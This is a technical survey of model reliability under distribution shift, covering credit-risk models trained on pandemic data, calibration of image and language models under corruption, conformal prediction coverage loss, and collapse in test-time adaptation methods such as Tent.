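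All three treatments assume that the next severe recession won't resemble 2020. If it brings similar support, the card model will overpredict losses again, although overpredicting is probably the safer mistake for a stress test. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) says that the 2026 test would generally keep the 2025 models while the Fed reviewed comments. None of the listed exceptions re-estimates card defaults, so the card model fitted without pandemic data stayed in use.

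### Separating the pandemic from the borrower

Breeden proposes to keep the pandemic data but remove the effect of the period before training the score. The first step is an age-period-cohort model, a method from epidemiology that splits the risk of default into three parts:

log-odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

F depends on the loan's age, a, because loans tend to default at certain ages. G depends on the date of origination, v, and captures the quality of the loans made then. H depends on the calendar date, t, and captures whatever affects all loans at once, including recessions and relief programmes. Default here means the first time a loan is 60 days past due.

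The data alone cannot fully separate the parts, because a loan's age is the calendar date minus the origination date. Trends in F and G could replace a steady upward trend in H without changing any prediction. Breeden resolves this by assuming H has no long-run trend, which seems reasonable for data that span several recessions.

The second step trains the credit score on one row per loan per month:

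log-odds of default for loan i = F(a) + H(t) + Σ cⱼ sᵢⱼ

The sᵢⱼ are characteristics of the loan and the borrower, and training sets their weights, cⱼ. F and H are offsets, meaning that their coefficients stay fixed at 1 during training. If defaults are low everywhere in some month, H already accounts for that, and the weights only need to account for why some borrowers did worse than others. The method needs no economic variables. Breeden had first tried an index of people receiving either wages or government support, but it missed the effects of forbearance.

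The offset removes a relief programme's effect completely only if the programme lowers everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Suppose H halves the odds of default during the relief period. For the invented lender, that would correctly turn 2% into 1%, but it would turn 10% into 5.3%, and high-use borrowers actually defaulted at 4%. A score trained on the relief period with this offset would then put their ordinary default rate at 7.7%, which is much closer to the true 10% than 4% is, but still too low. In a draft from March 2025, Breeden reports that H was the same for borrowers with high and low credit scores, within the margin of error, which supports the assumption for these mortgages.

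### The mortgage tests

The data came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from American lenders. Breeden estimated F and H from Fannie Mae's 30-year fixed-rate loans, going back to 1999. The scores used seven inputs, including the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the interest rate. Breeden trained each score on a two-year period between 2016 and 2023, then tested it on all the other periods and on Freddie Mac loans.

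Breeden compared logistic regression with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so a Gini of 0.54 corresponds to an AUC of 0.77. The draft gives these results for Fannie Mae loans in 2022–23:

| Training period | Logistic, no offsets | Logistic, offsets | Boosted trees, no offsets | Boosted trees, offsets |
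|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 2018–19 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2020–21 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Boosted trees trained on the pandemic years ranked later borrowers much worse than boosted trees trained on older data. The gap was similar on Freddie Mac loans, 0.37 against 0.50. The offsets reversed most of this loss in ranking performance. Pandemic training hurt logistic regression much less, and the offsets did not improve it. The boosted trees apparently learned more patterns specific to 2020–21.

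However, few lenders would train on those two years alone. Boosted trees trained on all of 2016–24 without offsets scored 0.54 on 2022–23. The training data included the test period, which makes the result look better than it should, but there is no sign that including the pandemic in a longer history did similar harm.

Breeden emphasises a different result, a gain of about 0.28 in Gini on 2020–21 data when the score includes the offsets. The article attributes this to better training, but that is hard to accept because the gain is just as large for scores trained on data from 2016–17, when there were no pandemic effects to correct. A simpler explanation is that the tests used the actual H for each month. If the test pools good and bad months, a score that includes H can rank a loan in a bad month above a loan in a good one without any additional information about the borrowers. *Learned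 Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* used a different method to bring economic conditions into a mortgage score, and its AUC on pandemic loans rose by only about 0.004, compared with the equivalent of 0.14 for Breeden's score.

The article also concludes that normalised pandemic data give better scores than leaving the period out. The table doesn't show this for 2022–23, when the pandemic-trained scores with offsets reached 0.50 and 0.52, while older data without offsets gave 0.54 or 0.55. The draft also describes a sample whose repayment records end in December 2019, which cannot have produced these results. The published article drops that description and reports the same average gain.

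Breeden works for Deep Future Analytics, a company that sells credit-risk models, though the article declares no conflict of interest. The article mentions larger benefits on banks' private data, which outsiders can't check.

The Gini also measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not how well it predicts the level of defaults. To forecast that level, a lender needs future values of H, which in early 2020 would have been guesses. Breeden also left G out of the score, although G showed that mortgages from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than their recorded characteristics implied.

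### Mortgage models retrained every year

Kündig and Sigrist (2024), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, tested how accurately models predicted the level of defaults as well as how well they ranked loans by risk. They used about 539,000 Freddie Mac mortgages and retrained five models every year on all earlier data to forecast the next year's defaults, from 2008 to 2022.

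Defaults in these data jumped in 2020 rather than falling, then returned to normal in 2021, probably because the dataset counts 90 days of skipped payments as default even under forbearance. Models retrained on the 2020 data therefore overestimated risk instead of underestimating it. All of them predicted very high worst-case losses for 2021, and those losses did not occur.

The overestimate was largest in the two models with a local risk term that changes over time. This term captures default risk that the other inputs cannot explain and carries part of it into the next year's forecast, which was useful after Hurricane Katrina and the housing crash. After 2020, however, it carried a one-year spike into the forecast for a year in which defaults were normal. The models whose local term is constant overestimated less.

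The boosted version with the time-varying term ranked risk most accurately of the five models over the 15 years, with an average AUC of 0.777, but its typical error in forecasting total losses was $496 million. The boosted version with the constant term was slightly less accurate at ranking, with an AUC of 0.772, but its typical error was $382 million. The linear versions showed the same pattern, so the extra error came from how strongly a model reacted to the latest year, not from machine learning. Adding 2021 to the training data corrected much of the problem, and the boosted model's estimate of how long local effects persist fell by more than half.

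### Loans made in 2021 and 2022

A credit score can mislead a lender even if nobody retrains the model behind it. Scores rose in 2020, and repayment of loans made after the rise shows whether the higher scores meant lower risk.

People who borrowed during the pandemic often repaid less reliably than earlier borrowers with the same credit scores. According to Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 performed like earlier loans to people with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points. Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores*, followed people whose scores had recently risen from below 600 to above it. After the pandemic, the gap between their card delinquency rate and the general rate was much wider than it had been for people with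 the same history in earlier years.

Looser lending and higher interest rates could also have raised defaults, but the three causes should have different effects. Score inflation would raise defaults among people with a given score, but not among people with a given rank in the population. Looser lending would add more low-ranked borrowers without changing the risk at each rank. Higher interest rates and prices would raise defaults at every rank, and on older loans too.

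The CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, an analysis by the US consumer finance regulator, comes closest to testing this. Slightly under 6% of cards opened in 2016 were seriously delinquent after two years, compared with 8% of cards opened in 2021 at about the same age. If a lender had used the 2016 rate to predict the 2021 rate, its forecast would have been about a quarter too low. Cards opened in earlier years showed no similar increase, which is evidence against general hardship as the main cause.

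Looser lending lowered the average score of people opening cards by about 10 points in 2020 and lowered it again in 2021, while score inflation raised the average for all consumers by about 10. Together these changes moved the typical new cardholder from about the 50th percentile to the 42nd. When the CFPB reweighted the newer cards to match the percentile ranks of 2016–19, almost all of the extra delinquency disappeared. This suggests that the scores still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but that a given score now meant a higher risk. Price inflation and interest rates may still have had effects that rising wages offset.

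It is less clear whether lenders knowingly took on more risk. In 2020 banks told the Federal Reserve that they were tightening their standards, yet the average rank of new cardholders fell. This is consistent with lenders relying on the score without noticing that its meaning had changed. In 2021 banks reported loosening their standards, so some of the extra risk was probably deliberate. The debate over scores predates the pandemic. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a Goldman Sachs analyst partly blamed changes in scores for a rise in missed car payments, while FICO blamed loans that combined several risky features outside the score, such as long terms and heavy debts.

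Interest rates are a more plausible explanation in mortgages. Breeden attributes the poor quality of loans from 2022 to 2024 to sudden rate rises, which changed who applied in ways that standard inputs miss. A lender could not have corrected for this change by using ranks.

### Scores after support ended

The rise in scores reversed only partly. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession*, found that the score at the 10th percentile climbed from 535 in early 2020 to 561 in mid-2021, then slipped to about 550 by late 2023. In mid-2023, the average score was still 14 points above its starting level. Of the people with middling scores (620 to 719) at the start of the pandemic, 38% had reached the top category three years later, compared with 28% in the three years after the Great Recession began. A lasting gain may reflect a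 real improvement in someone's finances, so it would be wrong to treat the whole rise as inflation.

Borrowers moving between categories also distorted the statistics that lenders watch. By the third quarter of 2023, 15.2% of subprime car loan balances were delinquent. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, recalculated the figure with every borrower's score frozen at its late-2019 level, and it fell to 10.4%. The same change lowered the figure for cards from 15.4% to 9.5%. The overall delinquency rate was 3.5% either way. Many of the better subprime borrowers had moved up a category, so the remaining group looked worse. A model retrained on default rates by score category would count part of this sorting as a rise in risk.

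Missed payments on federal student loans did not reappear in credit files until 2025. FICO reports that 14.1% of Generation Z saw their scores fall by at least 50 points in a year, more than double the share in 2021. Generation Z holds student loans twice as often as the population overall, but FICO also points to high prices and interest rates, so student loans do not explain every fall. Still, for several years borrowers could miss student loan payments and keep a good score, which became much less likely from 2025. A model trained on scores from those years learned a relation that changed again when the reporting resumed.

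### Whether retraining made the errors worse

Training on pandemic data made credit models worse in two mortgage experiments. Breeden's boosted trees ranked mortgages less accurately when trained only on pandemic data. In Kündig and Sigrist's experiment, learning from 2020 pushed forecasts for 2021 too high, especially in the models that reacted most to the latest year. This second experiment is more realistic because its models kept their full history and used only data from earlier years. However, it didn't include a version that skipped 2020, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

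The record shows only that retraining on pandemic data was a risk for the models lenders used. A fixed score whose meaning had changed would explain the losses on cards from 2021 and 2022 at least as well as a badly retrained model would. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare lenders that trained on pandemic data with similar lenders that did not.

Neither experiment shows a model becoming more confident while staying wrong. The Gini coefficient does not measure a model's stated confidence. In Kündig and Sigrist's boosted model with the time-varying term, the estimated variance of unexplained local risk rose from 0.45 to 1.13 after training on 2020, so the model attributed more of the variation in defaults to unobserved causes.

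## Experiments on model confidence under shift

Most experiments that compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy use images, because a researcher can blur a photograph of a dog by a chosen amount and still know that the right answer is "dog".

### How the experiments work

In some experiments, researchers train a classifier on clean images and then, without retraining it, test it on held-out images with increasing amounts of blur, noise or fog. Other experiments use test images from a new source, such as a different hospital's scanner. For each image, the classifier gives every class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. Researchers then compare confidence with accuracy, usually by calculating the expected calibration error (ECE).

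Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clean photographs and then blurred copies of them:

| Images | Group | Share of images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | More confident | 60% | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| Clean | Less confident | 40% | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| Blurred | More confident | 50% | 94% | 74% | 20 |
| Blurred | Less confident | 50% | 68% | 50% | 18 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points on the clean images and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 18 = 19 points, or 0.19, on the blurred ones. A model can become more overconfident even when its average confidence falls. Here, confidence fell from 85% to 81%, but accuracy fell much further, from 84% to 62%.

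Blurring a photograph changes the input but not the right label, so these experiments mostly concern covariate shift. They provide little evidence about cases like emergency relief, where the same borrower becomes less likely to default. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A lender who predicts the average default rate for everyone is perfectly calibrated in the training period but cannot tell one borrower from another. Many of the experiments therefore also report the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which penalises uninformative forecasts as well as miscalibrated ones.

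### Calibration worsens as the shift grows

The standard reference is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained networks on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased.

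They also tested whether various corrections would hold up. The most common one, temperature scaling, adjusts a finished model's confidence with a single number, T. The model gives each class k a score zₖ, and its probabilities become

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of clean held-out images.

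Suppose there are two classes and the winning score is typically 4 points higher than the other. Without scaling, the model's confidence is 98%. If it is right 88% of the time on clean images, T = 2 lowers its confidence to match. If the model produces the same scores for blurred images but is right only 60% of the time, matching its confidence to its accuracy would require a T of about 10. The developer cannot learn this from clean images.

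Ovadia and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low under mild distortion but increased significantly as the distortion grew, though temperature scaling was still better than no correction. The best method under strong distortion was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar images, which lowers the confidence of the average. The main tests used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network gave no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

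Accuracy on clean data was a poor predictor of behaviour under shift. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, an approximate Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on clean images but gave the best probabilities when the digits were heavily rotated or moved. Most of the other methods gave confident answers for images that contained no digits.

### Newer image models

Later work complicates this finding. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older network designs with three newer ones from the early 2020s. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. For example, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038.

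As distortion increased, the older models' ECE rose as expected, but the newer models' ECE fell. On a fresh set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On a much harder set, ECE stayed roughly stable for the newer models and rose sharply for the older ones. This last comparison is a little unfair to the older models, because the photographs in the harder set were chosen for having fooled one of them, ResNet-50.

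Under shift, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every model. The older models were already overconfident, so their calibration got worse. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the shift cancelled part of their error. Their ECE therefore fell, but this does not mean that they were better at recognizing the distorted images. Their confidence also rose less relative to accuracy than that of the older models.

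This is why temperature scaling can make calibration worse under shift. When a model is underconfident on clean images, temperature scaling raises its confidence, removing the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another of the newer models, it raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of distortion and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction.

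The advantage also seems to depend on the kind of image. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the photographs, ECE rose with the error rate in every design they tested, including ConvNeXt. They suggest that the earlier robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar images. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because their Vision Transformer was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and still behaved like the older models. The models also differed in their training methods, and the researchers did not try to separate the causes.

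### What improves calibration under real shifts

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur when a model is in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places.

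They also found, surprisingly, that temperature scaling works better under shift if the developer adds some irrelevant images to the clean ones. They used pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the clean images, even for medical tasks. No class is correct for a texture, so adding these pictures presumably raises T. In the two-class example, raising T from 2 to 3 would lower confidence from 88% to 79%. Overconfidence on blurred images, where accuracy is 60%, would shrink from 28 points to 19, but the model would become 9 points underconfident on clean images.

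Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several of their tasks. It also appeared when they discouraged extreme probabilities during training by combining label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 100%, with a penalty on predictions that are too concentrated. Among models trained from scratch without later recalibration, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but it often made calibration somewhat worse on familiar images. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering the model's confidence on all images, rather than from improving its ability to detect unfamiliar ones.

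Fine-tuning foundation models and using ensembles also helped on both familiar and shifted images. Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. After fine-tuning, they were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and a further test suggested that this was due to their pretraining rather than their size. The best overall results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging. Adding textures usually made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence.

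Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, try to avoid the trade-off during training. They remove fine detail from some training images, because models often rely on textures and noise patterns that change between sources. Filtering alone makes the model underconfident on ordinary images, so whenever a training step would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images, they remove the part of the step that does so. They report a 40% reduction in a measure closely related to ECE on tissue images from new hospitals. The correction is guaranteed not to worsen calibration only for small steps and only on the original kind of image, so the gain under shift is an experimental result.

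### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 image encoders, including foundation models for satellite images. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that a classifier can use. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from general photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels.

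On clean images, the satellite encoders and the general encoders did equally well, with accuracy of about 84% and expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%, and almost every model was overconfident. ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the general encoders. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not reduce these errors, which were 0.403 and 0.251 after scaling.

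These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hekler and colleagues. The satellite classifiers were close to calibrated on clean images, so they had little underconfidence to offset the loss of accuracy under shift, which was severe. At the highest level, cloud covered the whole scene and average accuracy was 15%. Models can't be expected to identify land hidden by cloud, but they should report low confidence in such cases, and these models often did not.

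Testing on clean images would not have helped a user choose a safer encoder. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again at the third level of cloud, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. Sending doubtful cases to a person for review would not have helped much either. When the researchers discarded the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the corruption increased, because many errors were among the confident predictions.

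The satellite encoders may have been more overconfident because they were too stable. Corrupting an image changed their output less than it changed the general encoders' output, which may have kept the confidence of the classifier on top from falling as much. The evidence is only a correlation across 15 encoders that also differ in design and size. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, was stable but had the fewest confident errors of all.

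Other corrections helped only partly. Small ensembles reduced the error somewhat at the third level of cloud, but for one encoder they increased it at the fifth. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that represents uncertainty about the classification rule itself, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The encoders stayed fixed, so fine-tuning them might give different results.

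### Confidence in language models

Further training can raise a language model's confidence faster than its accuracy, even without a shift. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. The model's ECE on held-out questions was lowest early in training and then rose, while its accuracy improved only slightly. Two image models followed the same pattern, and one of them, a ResNet-50, was best calibrated after 60 of its 200 passes through the training data.

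The usual training loss helps explain this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already correct. Training therefore keeps raising confidence after accuracy has levelled off. The ResNet-50 ended up almost as confident on images it had been unsure about early in training as on the easy ones. Xie and colleagues counter this by penalising the model for moving too far from its early predictions.

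The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the experiment shows how overconfidence develops in training, but not how it changes on unfamiliar questions. If language models behave like the image models above, a shift will make an already overconfident model more overconfident. The ECE in this experiment cannot confirm that inference.

### A Bayesian network that failed on pixelated images

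In principle, a Bayesian neural network might avoid overconfidence better than an ordinary one. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, the numbers that determine a network's output. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets of weights, sampled in proportion to their posterior probability. If the data leave several predictions plausible, the average should reflect that uncertainty.

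In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why Bayesian model averaging can fail badly when the inputs change. In earlier work, Izmailov and others had used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, to train a Bayesian network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on clean images was more than 5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training, but on the most heavily pixelated images it was only 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

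Their simplest explanation uses handwritten digits. The corner pixels of these images are always black, which the computer stores as zero. In a fully connected network, each neuron in the first layer receives

input = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. If xᵢ is zero in every training image, wᵢ has no effect on any training prediction, so the data contain no evidence about it. Its posterior is then the same as its prior, and each sampled network has a random value for that weight.

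This does no harm while the corners stay dark. Suppose there are 100 such "dead" pixels, the prior gives their weights a standard deviation of 0.1, and a corruption raises each pixel's brightness to 0.5. The random weights then add noise with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to every neuron's input. In a linear model, this noise would average out across the sampled networks. But a typical neuron passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones, so a neuron that should output zero now outputs 0.2 on average. The error then spreads through the later layers.

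Ordinary training avoids this problem as a side effect of the penalty it usually places on large weights. The weights of the dead pixels don't affect the fit to the training data, so the penalty shrinks them to zero. The trained network then ignores the corners, whatever appears in them. An ensemble of ordinary networks is protected in the same way, which fits the good results ensembles had in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

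The network that scored 44% was convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image, and no weight is tied to a particular corner. Izmailov and colleagues show that a more general version of the problem still applies. If some weighted sum of the pixels is the same in every training patch, the data can't constrain the weights in that direction. They tested this by adding noise to images of digits. Noise in directions where the training images hardly varied hurt the Bayesian network much more than the ordinary one, while noise in directions where the images varied a lot affected both networks about equally.

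A good set of weights was available to the Bayesian network, since ordinary training found one, but the posterior stayed as wide as the prior in directions where the training inputs did not vary. The misspecified learners described earlier had the opposite problem, because their posteriors narrowed around a wrong answer. Artificially sharpening the Bayesian network's posterior gave little improvement overall. A prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs do not vary worked better. It made the Bayesian networks much more robust in most tests, though they still did worse than ordinary training on images with altered contrast.

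In a Bayesian credit model, a forbearance marker that was zero for every loan before 2020 could have the same effect as a dead pixel. But the 44% and 69% are accuracies, so they don't measure how confident the network was when it was wrong. The sampling method is also so slow that the researchers could use it only on small networks, and they note that several approximations that need less computation perform well under shift.

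### Conformal prediction across the pandemic

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set will contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee doesn't rely on the model's probabilities being right.

For this, the developer needs a calibration set of cases that the model has not trained on. In one common version, a case's score is the total probability the model gives to the true answer and every answer it ranks higher. If the model gives four answers probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the second is correct, the score is 0.85. A high score means the true answer was far down the model's list.

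Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, and the 90th-lowest score is 0.93. For a new case, the method includes every answer whose score would be at most 0.93. With the probabilities above, the running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, so the set contains the first two answers. If the new case comes from the same process as the calibration cases, its true answer's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The set includes the true answer if that score falls in one of the lowest 90 positions, which has a 90% chance of happening.

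This argument works even if the model is poor, although a poor model will need larger sets. It requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. After a shift, true answers may fall further down the model's list, and a threshold that covered 90% of the old cases may cover far fewer of the new ones. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so coverage for a particular group can be below 90% even without a shift.

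Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured this loss on business supply-chain records, using boosted trees for eight tasks such as predicting a customer's payment terms. Lee trained the models on records up to February 2020, used the first half of the records from February to July 2020 for calibration, checked coverage on the second half, and tested on records from after July. As a placebo test, Lee repeated the exercise on pre-pandemic records, training on 2018 and testing on the second half of 2019.

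| Prediction task | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Loss (points) | Placebo loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
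| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Averages over 50 runs, with a target of 90%.*

The placebo test makes it unlikely that such losses were a routine effect of ageing data, but it doesn't show that the pandemic caused them. The models still had roughly the intended coverage in the later part of the period from February to July 2020, when the pandemic was well under way, and failed only afterwards. For at least two of the three worst tasks, the most important input was a transaction number, which identifies a single sale and so is a weak basis for predicting later ones. Hardly any of the numbers in the training data appeared again in the test data. Chance also mattered. On the shipping-point task, more than half the runs kept coverage close to 90%, and a minority of failures pulled down the average.

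In the three worst tasks, the models became more confident as coverage collapsed, even though they had not been updated. Their predicted probabilities became more concentrated, often on the wrong answer. In two tasks where coverage fell moderately, the probabilities spread out, as one would hope.

Lee also tried to repair the coverage. One method, which adjusts the threshold as true answers arrive, recovered 48 to 72 points on the three worst tasks, mainly by making the sets very large. For the sales group, the sets contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be of much use.

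Retraining the model every quarter gave less certain results. Coverage rose by 18.9 points for shipping conditions and 15.5 for payment terms, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% for the sales group. Lee ran this test with a single random seed, although results varied widely between seeds. The gain for shipping conditions had a p-value of 0.036, but 0.11 after correcting for the three tasks tested, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it would recover only about a quarter of the average loss on that task.

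## Experiments on models that train on their own predictions

In most of the image experiments so far, the classifier stayed fixed while the photographs changed. In test-time adaptation, the classifier also changes. It learns from its own predictions because the new photographs have no labels.

### How Tent works

Most later methods build on Tent, short for "test entropy". Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measured a classifier's uncertainty about an image by the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

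H = −Σ p_c log p_c

After each batch of images, Tent adjusts the classifier to lower the average entropy of its predictions. A prediction that gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80. At 90%, 7% and 3% the entropy is 0.39, and at 100% for one class it is zero.

The adjustment affects less than 1% of the network's parameters, all of them in layers that rescale its internal signals:

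output = γ × (signal − μ) / σ + β

Tent recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each new batch, then adjusts γ and β slightly to lower entropy. Only the second step trains the model on its own predictions, and it accounted for less of the improvement. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the unadapted network's error was 40.8%. Recalculating μ and σ cut this to 17.3%, and the full method reached 14.3%.

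The second step relies on confident predictions being right more often, which was still true on the corrupted images. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by a single number, with cats near −1, dogs near 1 and the boundary at 0. Fog adds 0.6 to the number for every image, so cats are near −0.4 and dogs near 1.6. Most cats are still on the correct side, but the classifier is unsure about them. Moving the boundary to the right makes it much surer about the cats and only slightly less sure about the dogs. The average entropy falls until the boundary reaches the correct position at 0.6, midway between the two groups.

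If the fog adds 1.5 instead, cats are near 0.5 and the classifier calls most of them dogs. Moving the boundary to the left, away from both groups, now makes every prediction surer. The classifier ends up calling every image a dog, with growing confidence. (Recalculating μ would undo either shift if the batch held equal numbers of cats and dogs, but real corruption is less uniform.)

Tent's results on digits are consistent with this pattern. A network trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent cut the error to 10.0%. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%.

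A model can always minimize Tent's objective by predicting the same class for every image with 100% confidence, because its predictions then have zero entropy. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues expected to avoid such trivial solutions by tuning shared parameters on whole batches. But in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Han, Na and Hwang (2025) observed Tent collapsing to a single class. They also point out that the gradient of the entropy is zero once predictions are fully confident, so minimizing entropy can't help the model recover.

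Tent also can't respond to a pure concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before.

### Streams of 7.5 million images

Early tests adapted a model to one corruption at a time and reset it before the next. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the model keeps adapting. They built a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one corruption fades into another over 7.5 million images, ten times as many as in the previous standard test. They chose the mixtures so that an unadapted network's accuracy stayed at about 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the difficulty. A decline in an adapting model's accuracy therefore comes from the adaptation, not from harder images.

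They also tried a simple remedy, called RDumb, which restores the original model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Between resets, RDumb adapts like ETA, an existing method that trains only on confident predictions and skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA is ETA with an added penalty for moving far from the original weights.

| Method | Accuracy, older test | Accuracy, CCC medium |
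|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recalculating μ and σ only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA did very well on the older test but failed almost completely on the longer one. RDumb is essentially ETA with resets, so the difference between ETA's 1.1% and RDumb's 38.9% shows how much the resets matter. Six of the seven published methods in the comparison that trained on their own predictions did worse on the medium streams than the model that never adapted. Averaged over all the test sets, Tent scored 9.2%, the model that never adapted 20.5%, EATA 35.5% and RDumb 37.9%.

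EATA, the one method that had not collapsed, also did worse than the unadapted model when Press and colleagues switched to a vision transformer, a different network design. On the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, the unadapted model 42.0%, and RDumb 50.2%.

Recalculating μ and σ from each batch never caused a collapse, because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. Models collapse when errors accumulate. A wrong but confident prediction changes the parameters, which makes similar mistakes more likely on the next batch. The results include accuracy but not calibration, so they don't show how overconfident the collapsed models were, but Tent's objective rewards confidence whether or not the predictions are right.

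### Slower collapse and better-timed resets

Han and colleagues tried to remove the cause of collapse with a method called ranked entropy minimisation. It hides more and more of the parts of an image most likely to contain the object. The model is trained to match its prediction from a fuller version of the image, and to become less certain as more is hidden. A model that always predicts the same class with full confidence fails the second requirement.

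They tested it on 15 corruptions in a row, without resetting the model between them. The average error was 55.8% with no adaptation, 51.0% with Tent and 39.2% with their method. Plain pseudo-labelling collapsed suddenly. Its error was 45.7% on the ninth corruption, frost, then 93.8% on fog and 98.5% on a change of brightness, where the unadapted model's error was only 26.4%.

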